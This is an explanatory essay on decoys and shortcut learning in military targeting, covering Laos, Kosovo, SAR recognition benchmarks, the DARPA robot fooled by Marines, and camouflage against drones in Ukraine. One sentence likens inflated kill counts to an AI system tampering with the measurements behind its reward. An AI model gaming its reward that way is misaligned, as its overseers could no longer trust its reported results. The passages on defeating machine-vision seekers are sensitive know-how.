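Much of the North Vietnamese response was camouflage in the broad sense. Crews laced vines, fresh branches and even potted plants into canopies over the road, and they built bridges just below the surface of rivers. Engineers cut bypasses around stretches of road that had sensors. Porters with bicycles, oxcarts and boats carried supplies past sensors meant to detect trucks. Drivers also learned the American timetable and ran convoys after the day patrols left in the late afternoon and before the gunships, which needed darkness for protection, arrived.

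The North Vietnamese looked for the sensors too. One of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, said they believed they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. Once they knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy or avoid them.

There is little evidence for the popular story that the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors by playing tapes of truck engines. Nalty mentions it only as something they could "perhaps" have done. The tapes would have been a decoy of the same kind as Foxer, the noisemaker that ships towed against homing torpedoes. They would have been cheap and might well have worked.

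Attacks on old wrecks are better documented. Project CHECO found some signs that crews had attacked derelict trucks and claimed them as kills. A derelict looks like a truck but carries no supplies, so it works as a decoy even if nobody left it there on purpose. These attacks probably explain only a small part of the inflated kill count, since most attacks were on moving trucks. The largest identified cause was the Americans' own rule about direct hits by gunships.

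### Kosovo: three counts of the same tanks

Investigators could inspect the ground in Kosovo after the bombing, unlike in Laos. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Its pilots spent much of the campaign above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to stay clear of air defences. The Serbs hid their vehicles and put out dummies. They made dummy guns from black logs on old truck wheels, and a dummy missile launcher from the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. They also stretched plastic sheeting across a river to look like a bridge, and NATO bombed it repeatedly.

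The dummies mostly had to fool people rather than software, because pilots and image analysts chose the targets and judged the results. Three counts of destroyed targets followed.

| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Newsweek, May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

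The June figures were wartime estimates that relied heavily on pilots' reports and aerial images. For the September count, a NATO team visited strike sites and combined what it found with cockpit video, aerial and satellite images, and interviews with aircrew. It counted all successful hits, not only burnt-out wrecks. Newsweek's figures came from an Air Force report that, according to the magazine, senior officers had suppressed. Investigators searched the sites by helicopter and on foot and found physical evidence for only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed.

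The Pentagon denied that there had been a cover-up. It said the ground search was only one part of the evidence, and that the Serbs had had weeks to remove damaged equipment before the searchers arrived.

The dispute is about how to interpret a missing wreck. Armies do recover damaged tanks, so 14 is probably too low for the number hit. But if 93 is right, the Serbs must have removed or driven away about 79 of them, roughly 85%, which would have been hard during a bombing campaign. Cockpit video can't settle the dispute because, from 15,000 feet, a bomb hitting a good dummy looks much the same as one hitting a real tank. NATO probably hit between 14 and 93 tanks, but the two counts don't narrow the range much further.

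### When the score rewards hitting decoys

An inflated score isn't always harmful. If every kind of strike is overcounted by the same factor, a commander who compares them will still choose the best one. The stricter rule cut the gunships' count for 1970–71 from 7.7 trucks per sortie to about 3.5, but they still ranked above fighter-bombers, which managed only about 0.3 even with damaged trucks included.

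Decoys are more dangerous because an enemy can put more of them in one place than another. Suppose an aircraft hits 2 real trucks per sortie on road A, and 1 real truck and 5 dummies per sortie on road B. The crews can't tell dummies from real trucks, so they report 2 kills per sortie on road A and 6 on road B.

| Ten sorties | Reported kills | Real kills |
|---|---|---|
| Five on each road | 40 | 15 |
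| All ten on road B | 60 | 10 |

A commander who follows the reports will send everything to road B. The score then rises by half while the number of real trucks destroyed falls by a third. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because the crew used appearance both to identify a target and to judge the strike. A dummy that passed the first test had a good chance of passing the second. A similar problem arises in AI training when a system can tamper with the measurements that determine its reward.

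The Air Force did use this kind of feedback to direct strikes in Laos. When controllers couldn't see a suspected supply dump through the trees, they sent in strikes until something burned or blew up, then sent more to the same place until fires and explosions became less frequent. Project CHECO reports that in 1970–71, 19 areas received less than 10% of the strikes on truck parks and stores but produced 83% of the secondary explosions. The method was probably sensible, because a long series of large explosions is hard to fake. It would have been much less sensible if a few drums of burning fuel had been enough to bring the bombers back.

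Other evidence exposed the inflated counts: photographs of trucks in North Vietnam, requests for imports, a firing test on real trucks, and investigators on foot in Kosovo. A dummy on the road couldn't affect any of these. But most of this evidence arrived months late and covered a whole season or a whole war, so it was little help in deciding which road to bomb the next night.

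## The tank-detector legend and what radar recognition networks use

The inflated truck counts in Laos came largely from a rule that people had chosen and could later tighten. Nobody chooses the rule inside a trained network, so people can take longer to notice that it is the wrong one. The best-known warning about this, a story about tanks, is probably untrue, but radar researchers have documented a similar case that has lasted for more than twenty years.

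### The network that learned the weather

Jeff Kaufman gives a common version of the story in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

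The pseudonymous writer Gwern and several others searched for a primary source for the story for more than five years without finding one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern concludes that it is a legend. The versions differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In another version, the shadows fell at different angles because the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. Sometimes the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts, and one person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992 without a source. Kaufman points out that Dreyfus called it a "legend" in an article but dropped the word in a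 book.

The story may have started with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. In a 2013 email, he recalled saying at the talk, about fifty years earlier, that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't mention anyone checking this.

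Gwern suspects that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a recogniser for tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. The Army classified their final reports, which would explain why nobody answered Fredkin in public. The link is a reasonable guess. If it is right, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong about that system, because an early report from the project describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness.

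Gwern also thinks the story misdirects attention. Biased data is a real problem, but the story exaggerates it and makes failures look obvious and funny. Engineers now usually start with a network trained on a million varied photographs, and they randomly brighten and darken the training images. If a network relied on the sky, a heat map of the pixels that matter most would quickly show it. Engineers can also retrain the network on the errors it makes in use. Gwern worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal well, because better data can't fix the goal and a more capable system does more damage.

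The historical case is convincing, and the point about goals is fair, but the optimism about biased data is less justified for weapons. Retraining on errors requires someone to notice them, which aircrews over Laos often couldn't do. The other safeguards work best when images are plentiful and varied. Gwern gives a real example of what can happen when they aren't. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier learned to use the bubbles to identify the insects.

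### MSTAR

Radar images of military vehicles are scarce and expensive, and researchers have often collected them much as Dietterich's students did, one class at a time in one place. The standard dataset is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force collected in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of radar target recognition studies still rely on it.

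In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below horizontal (the depression angle) and then identifies the vehicle in images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right.

Each image shows a bright vehicle, the dark radar shadow behind it and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. In MSTAR, the ground reveals the type of vehicle, though it shouldn't. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the images of one type often all have the same background. MSTAR's grassland looks uniform, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and water content of the plants all affect the echo. They also found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between vehicle types, and that these differences were much the same in the training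 and test images.

The first warnings were Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005), which *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) credits with showing that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the clutter. In 2018, F. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone and got over 40% right, where guessing would give 10%. That year Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps of a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Gwern expects this kind of check to alarm researchers, but MSTAR remained the standard benchmark.

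### Hiding or replacing the ground

To find out what a network uses, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained one on complete MSTAR images and then blacked out part of each test image (*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*). The network scored 98% on complete images, 27% with the vehicle hidden and 33% with the ground hidden, so hiding the ground lowered its score nearly as much as hiding the vehicle.

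They also tested every other combination, which makes it possible to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much a region adds to the score over all the orders in which someone could reveal the regions. If v is the accuracy with only the listed regions visible, and C, T and S are the clutter, target and shadow, then the clutter's share is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

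= ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33

Assuming that a completely black image scores 10%, the same as guessing, the clutter accounts for 33 of the 88 percentage points above chance, the vehicle for 41.5 and the shadow for 13.5. Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values from the networks' internal scores instead of their accuracy. In eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%.

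The network never saw black patches in training, so it may fail just because the patches are unfamiliar. The results for single vehicles can also mislead. With the ZIL truck hidden, the network still labelled 97% of the truck's images correctly, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have answered "ZIL" whenever it was unsure. They also point out that some radar energy bounces between the vehicle and the ground, so the ground close to a vehicle may carry real information about its shape.

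Peng and colleagues avoided the black patch by leaving the vehicle and its shadow unchanged and replacing the ground with real ground that the same sensor had recorded elsewhere. Six networks that had scored 96% to 98% lost between 48 and 73 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the masking tests because the networks often misclassified the vehicle even though it was fully visible.

The same team greatly reduced the problem by also training on copies of each image with blank or noisy ground. The loss on new ground fell to less than 5 points, while the score on the ordinary test dropped by at most 1.3 points. Their method needs an outline of the vehicle and shadow in every training image. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) tries to separate the vehicle from the ground without these outlines.

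### Shaya's tests on a newer benchmark

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone imaged its 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Having to handle five kinds of place might make a network pay less attention to the ground, and Shaya tested whether it does.

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on photographs, and trained separate copies on different versions of the images. The background-only control set the pixels in a square containing the vehicle to zero, and the target-only control kept that square and set everything else to zero. Shaya masked the test images the same way as the training images, so the blank areas were not new to the networks.

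The position of the blank square could help the network identify the vehicle, because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR sit off centre and vans, for example, might tend to be near the left edge. Shaya therefore trained another copy on the mask alone, without the radar image. It scored 5.2%, against 2.5% for guessing, so position explains very little of the background-only score. The square couldn't reveal the vehicle's size, because it was the same size for every vehicle in a given test.

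| Accuracy, average of three training runs | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new images of the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels covered everything except a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The vehicles fit in roughly 40 by 40 pixels, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023). A smaller blank square of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%. The clues were therefore spread across the ground, so echoes bouncing off the vehicle are unlikely to explain most of them.

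The vehicle alone gives 98.5% and the ground alone gives 73.3%. Either part is enough for a good result, so the 73.3% isn't the ground's share of the full score. A background-only test shows that the ground contains a usable shortcut, but the network trained on full images might not use it.

The shortcut in ATRNet-STAR may come partly from the random division of its images into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientation of the waves it sends and receives), which count as separate images. A random split will often put some of the four in training and the rest in testing, so the network is tested on patches of ground it has already seen.

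The official scene-change test avoids this by training on sandstone and bare soil and testing on city, factory and woodland scenes. Accuracy on full images fell to 22.8%. Removing most of the background raised it to 30.8%, so the network trained on full images had evidently been relying on the ground, which lowered its accuracy in new places.

Liu and colleagues had suspected background interference, and Shaya presents this result as a direct measurement of it. But performance on full images fell 74 points when the scene changed, and masking recovered only 8 of them. Trees and buildings can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to it, which masking the surroundings can't undo. The mask also left a square of 80 by 80 pixels visible, while the median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical "vehicle-only" image was still ground. A tighter mask might recover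 more.

Shaya then tried SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a large, broadly trained network that engineers adapt to particular tasks. Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Even with this radar training, SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt when the vehicle was missing, scoring 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. The two models scored almost the same on full images.

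Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The test shows only that it can extract more information from the background. In new scenes it scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on vehicles alone, a gain of 9 points from masking, compared with 8 for ConvNeXt. The larger gain fits Shaya's conclusion, but the difference is too small to confirm it. One possible explanation, which Shaya didn't test, is that learning to fill in missing patches made the network good at modelling ground texture.

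### Viewing angle

The standard MSTAR test changes the depression angle by only 2° between training and test images. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of those angles, always with 230 images per vehicle. When the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at 45°.

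Training on more angles didn't help when the number of images stayed the same. For tests at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, but splitting the same number of images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half of them came from a less useful angle.

Geometry explains why the same vehicle can look so different. At depression angle θ, something of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ on flat ground. Its top also appears closer to the radar than its base, by h × tan θ, because the echo from the top returns sooner. Engineers call this layover. For a vehicle 2 metres high:

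| Depression angle | Shadow | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

Networks trained at other angles performed worst when tested at 60°. Shaya's untested explanation is that shadows, layover and the strongest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles. Layover does, but shadows change most between 15° and 30°, so they can't be the reason.

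Angle can also become a shortcut. Real recognition systems compare images with a library that has gaps. Shaya imitated this by training a network on 30 vehicles at both 15° and 60°, and on another 10 at 15° only. At 60°, the network recognised those 10 just 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at 60°. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 vehicles, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from 60° must be one of them. An operator would see good results for most vehicles at that angle and have little reason to suspect the rest.

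### Why the test score stays high, and what an enemy could do

A network that relies on the ground passes the MSTAR test because the test images contain the same misleading pattern as the training images, just as the hull-colour rule passed with grey warships. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but they differed by 6 points with the vehicle removed. A test ten times as large, with images from the same fields, would give a more precise score but still not reveal the problem.

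An enemy could exploit such a network without touching the vehicle. Peng and colleagues left every pixel of the vehicle and its shadow unchanged in their experiment. They also tested the original ground made 3 decibels brighter, which doubles the power of its echo. That change alone lowered the six networks' accuracy by between 35 and 73 points. A crew that parks on gravel instead of grass might cause a similar failure by accident. Ordinary camouflage changes the proxy features of the target itself, but here some of those features are in the ground around it, which is also why a pattern placed beside a vehicle can fool the network.

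It would be harder to use the ground as a decoy. These networks assign every image to one of the vehicle types they were trained on, even when it contains no vehicle, but a complete system would normally discard empty ground before it reached them. A bare patch of the grass associated with tanks therefore wouldn't pass as one. A cheap reflector on that grass might work better, but none of these experiments tested it.

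It isn't known how far any of this applies to weapons in service. Shaya is a single author who used public benchmarks, one of which contains only civilian vehicles, and only the brightness of each pixel. Military radars can also use the echo's phase, which is where each returning wave is in its cycle. In the official scene-change test, Liu and colleagues found that two networks using phase scored 26% and 30%, which was still poor but better than all but one of the networks that used brightness alone. Armies may also have trained their systems on far more varied ground. An army with its own images could run the background-only and target-only controls before accepting a system, which would take two extra training runs.

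## Disguises outside the training data: cardboard boxes, tyres and stripes

The radar networks failed when researchers put a vehicle on ground that wasn't in the training images. Soldiers have tried something similar against cameras by changing how the target looks. The soldiers had no access to the software, unlike researchers who compute patterns against a known model, and used whatever was at hand.

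### The Marines and the robot

In the best-known case, eight US Marines sneaked up on a robot that was supposed to detect people, during a test for DARPA's Squad X programme. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes ground and air robots that scout ahead of an infantry squad with cameras and radar and report to the soldiers' handheld devices. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, told the story to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who published it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

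Root thought people were harder to recognise than tanks, because a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, but a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the engineers gathered training data by having a squad of Marines walk around in front of the system for six days. On the seventh day they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and held a game. Any Marine who reached the robot and touched it undetected would win.

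The robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation that the AI "had been trained to detect humans walking" and nothing else. This fits the somersaults best, because a somersaulting Marine is in full view but in postures that six days of walking didn't include. More training data would probably have helped the AI detect them. A Marine under a box, however, is barely visible. Even a detector trained on every human posture would find only a box in the image, so it would need another rule, such as an alarm for anything that approaches.

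The story doesn't include how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it without a disguise that day. If it often missed them too, the disguises may have added little. The small number of Marines matters less. There were seven attempts, counting the pair under the box as one, and if the robot had an even chance of detecting each, all seven would succeed only once in 128 games.

A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The spokesperson gave no figures. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023, and the technology has advanced a great deal since.

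### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on the upper fuselage and, in some cases, along the wings.

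The site suspected that the tyres were a defence against a new Ukrainian missile. On 23 August, Ukraine had used a land-attack version of its Neptune anti-ship missile for the first time. Satellite navigation brings the missile to the right area, where an infrared camera searches for a match for an image stored before launch. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. Russia had apparently tried a similar defence earlier that year, when Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, a Western cruise missile with a comparable seeker. Ships of the Black Sea Fleet appeared with large areas blacked out, probably to break up their outlines.

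The timing is suggestive, but the new Neptune reportedly had a range of about 400 km, so it would have needed more fuel and a smaller warhead to reach Engels-2. Ukraine's Western suppliers didn't allow it to fire Storm Shadow into Russia. If the theory is right, the tyres were a precaution against an attack that wasn't yet possible. Some people thought the tyres were padding against small drones. The War Zone considered this less likely, because no tyres had appeared after earlier drone attacks on the base. Tyres would also feed any fire a drone started, and ground crews had to take them off before every flight.

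### Stored images and learned detectors

How tyres might defeat a stored image is fairly easy to work out. Take normalised cross-correlation, r, as the measure of a match, and suppose the aircraft fills a share p of the stored image, and the aircraft and the ground each have a uniform brightness. If tyres cover a share q of the aircraft and look exactly like the ground to the infrared camera, then

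r = √[(1 − q)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − q))]

The table gives r for an aircraft that fills a fifth of the image. The last column is for tyres that contrast with the ground twice as strongly as the bare aircraft does.

| Share of aircraft covered | r if tyres look like the ground | r if tyres stand out twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.46 | 0.96 |

If the missile needs an r of at least 0.7, covering half the aircraft is enough to prevent a match, but only if the tyres blend into the tarmac. Tyres that stand out have little effect because the outline of the aircraft remains visible. These figures only illustrate the principle, since real seekers may compare edges instead of brightness, and the contrast between rubber, metal and concrete changes with the weather and time of day.

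No such formula exists for a learned detector, because the effect of the tyres depends on which features the network learned in training. Tyres could lower the score a lot if the network relies on the outline of the wings, but they might do almost nothing if it relies on the engines and tail, so the only way to find out their effect is to test it.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI in September 2024, saying that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as confirming its theory.

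Moore's remarks are weaker confirmation than the headline suggests. The theory was about missiles that carry a stored image, while Moore was talking about models that users could retrain on newly labelled images, which means learned detectors. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and gave no test results. No public evidence shows that tyres have ever made a missile miss or abort.

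The remedies differ as well. Planners could load a missile with a new image of the tyre-covered bomber, but crews might arrange the tyres differently after the next flight. Engineers can train a learned detector on many arrangements, and it may then cope with new ones. Moore worried that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

### Striped trucks and the Hornet drone

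At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold black and white began to appear on social media. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered almost the whole truck, including the wheels. According to a Russian report, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), the striped pattern was meant to counter the Hornet drone's optical systems.

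The Hornet is an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026), says the drone comes from Swift Beat, a company owned by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It also says the drone's machine vision works under jamming and even without a link to the operator. Khomenko, in *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, describes April footage of a Hornet with automated targeting hitting military trucks.

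The drone's software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change, so one person can supervise several drones. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, insists that a human always authorises the strike, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reports.

Drones were doing serious damage to Russian supply lines by then. Open-source investigators counted more than 60 trucks burnt on two highways in three weeks of May, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026).

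The paint looks like "dazzle", which the Royal Navy introduced for its ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a U-boat commander to judge a ship's course and speed, and therefore to aim a torpedo, but he could still see the ship. The paint on the trucks is supposed to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in his Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint might work by pushing vehicles "out of distribution" for the classifier. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that recognition models learn from texture, markings and colour as well as shape. Russian vehicles tend to have similar paint schemes, so a model may well have come to depend on them.

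This is a good reason to think the stripes could work, but it doesn't show that they do. The classifier may still label the vehicle a truck, because the paint leaves its size, outline and shadow mostly unchanged. The paint also doesn't change the road, which could matter if the drone's network relies on the surroundings as heavily as the radar networks did.

### Heat, human eyes and a mark to hunt

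The stripes may not work against thermal cameras, which record the heat a surface gives off. At long infrared wavelengths, black and white paint emit heat about equally well, so stripes at the same temperature look alike. In strong sunshine the black stripes would warm up more and the pattern might show, but the hot engine would still stand out. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) reports the view of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that an operator using a thermal camera may not notice the paint.

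That objection applies only to drones whose recognition software uses a thermal image. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the result depends partly on how a drone combines its optical and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

The stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to a person than dull green paint would, so The War Zone suggests that they are meant for the stage when software searches on its own. An operator who supervises several drones may check only what the software flags, and so miss a striped truck that it didn't flag.

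Whether the paint helps therefore depends on how much of the searching software does. Suppose software finds 80% of plain trucks but only 40% of striped ones, while a person watching the video finds 60% of plain trucks and 80% of striped ones. These numbers are invented. If software does a share s of the searching and people do the rest, the chance of finding a truck is

plain: 0.8s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 + 0.2s

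striped: 0.4s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.4s

The two are equal when software does one third of the searching (s = 1/3). If it does less, the stripes make the truck easier to find. In July 2026, Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators, though it predicted that AI would take on more of the work.

The War Zone points out that developers could also train a drone to hunt for the stripes themselves, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. The stripes could then hurt Russia more than having no camouflage at all. A plain KAMAZ may belong to a civilian haulier, but a striped one is almost certainly military, so the stripes are a better proxy for "Russian military truck" than any feature the truck had before. If retraining raised the software's success on striped trucks from 40% to 90% in the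 example above, striped trucks would be easier to find than plain ones for any value of s. Russia could respond by painting stripes on wrecks as decoys.

### New paint and retraining

Humphreys expects any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life". Ukrainian developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of vehicles with the new paint, Russia would then change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Something like this may already be happening. A Brave1 spokesperson said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers adapt in response.

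The advantage goes to whichever side adapts faster. If one side introduces a new pattern every P days and the other needs R days to collect images and retrain, each pattern works for a fraction R/P of its life, or all of it if R is larger than P. With a new pattern every 30 days, each one works for its whole life against a developer who needs Moore's six months, but for less than a quarter of it against a developer who needs a week.

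The stripes may themselves shorten R. Someone has to find and label examples of the new paint in drone footage, and the striped trucks that fooled the software would be the easiest for a person to spot.

The cycle also need not go on forever. Developers could paint thousands of random patterns onto computer models of trucks and train on all of them before Russia had used any. Peng and colleagues made networks depend less on the ground in radar images by varying it in training, and varying the paint might work in the same way. If it did, Russia would have to change the outline of its trucks instead, which is harder than painting them. But The War Zone says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited supply of patterns.

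### Evidence from the road, and the Lancet that hit debris

There is no good public evidence that the stripes have saved any trucks. Showing that they have would require comparing how often drones find and hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Some of the strongest doubts came from pro-war Russian bloggers. Charter 97 quotes the channel Two Majors as saying the paint could help only if the truck were driving "in a herd of zebras". The channel reported that the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage in an experiment. These are large general-purpose systems, whereas a drone runs its software on a small onboard computer and often views a truck from far away and above. The experiment shows that the stripes don't defeat machine vision in general, but it reveals little about the Hornet.

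Reports from later that year don't settle the matter. In late October, Rossiyskaya Gazeta described a fuel tanker's dashcam video in which gunners escorting the convoy shot down a Hornet as it dived at the leading vehicle. Hornets were evidently still attacking convoys five months after the stripes appeared, and at least one convoy relied on guns for protection. The article doesn't mention stripes, and the trucks may not have had any.

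A video of a drone swerving away from a striped truck would be weak evidence that the stripes worked, because drones also miss undisguised targets. In 2023 the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, received a machine-vision mode that was meant to store the image of a target and stay locked onto it, even if it moved. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

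Nobody has reported an attempt to deceive that drone, and the cause of the failure isn't known. The tracker may have drifted. As the drone approaches, the vehicle looks larger and may turn, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored image. If each update includes a little more of the background, the lock can shift to something nearby.

Other drones had similar trouble. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw", saying that the drones struggled to follow moving targets and that their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. The Hornet is newer and may be much better. But if the vehicle in the Lancet footage had been painted with stripes, many viewers would have credited the paint.

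## Cheap decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russia painted its trucks to stop software from recognising them. Both armies in Ukraine also put out decoys that are easily mistaken for real targets and cost far less than the missiles they attract.

### Wood, air and mannequins

In 2022, Ukrainian troops set up wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drone crews identified the launchers by their outline, which the copies reproduced, and passed the copies' positions to warships in the Black Sea. Within weeks the copies had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*, which relays a Washington Post report.

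Inflatable launchers work in much the same way. *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (Rivero, 2024) describes a video in which a Russian drone crew follows an M270, a heavier rocket launcher, and loses sight of it. The crew scans a tree line, sees the front end of an M270 and calls in an Iskander ballistic missile, which can cost more than $3 million. The missile hits an inflatable decoy. The crew had good reason to expect a launcher nearby, so seeing part of one was enough to convince them.

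Many of these inflatables also contain heat sources to make them look real to a thermal camera, according to Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. Engineers are exploring smoke generators to imitate exhaust and transmitters to send false radio or radar signals.

Mannequins imitate the outline of a soldier. Rivero mentions that mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv drew fire from Russian tanks in the first weeks of the war. Russia has since adopted the idea to fool Ukrainian drones, according to *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026). With a thermal camera, an unheated mannequin should be easy to tell from a soldier, and it never moves.

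The Russian army made its crews easier to fool by offering bounties for Western equipment. Rivero blames the bounties for trigger-happy operators and dishonest reports. A crew that earns money for a video of a burning launcher has little reason to check the target carefully before firing or to correct the report afterwards. The truck counts in Laos had a similar weakness, though no money was involved.

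### The dummy beside the real launcher

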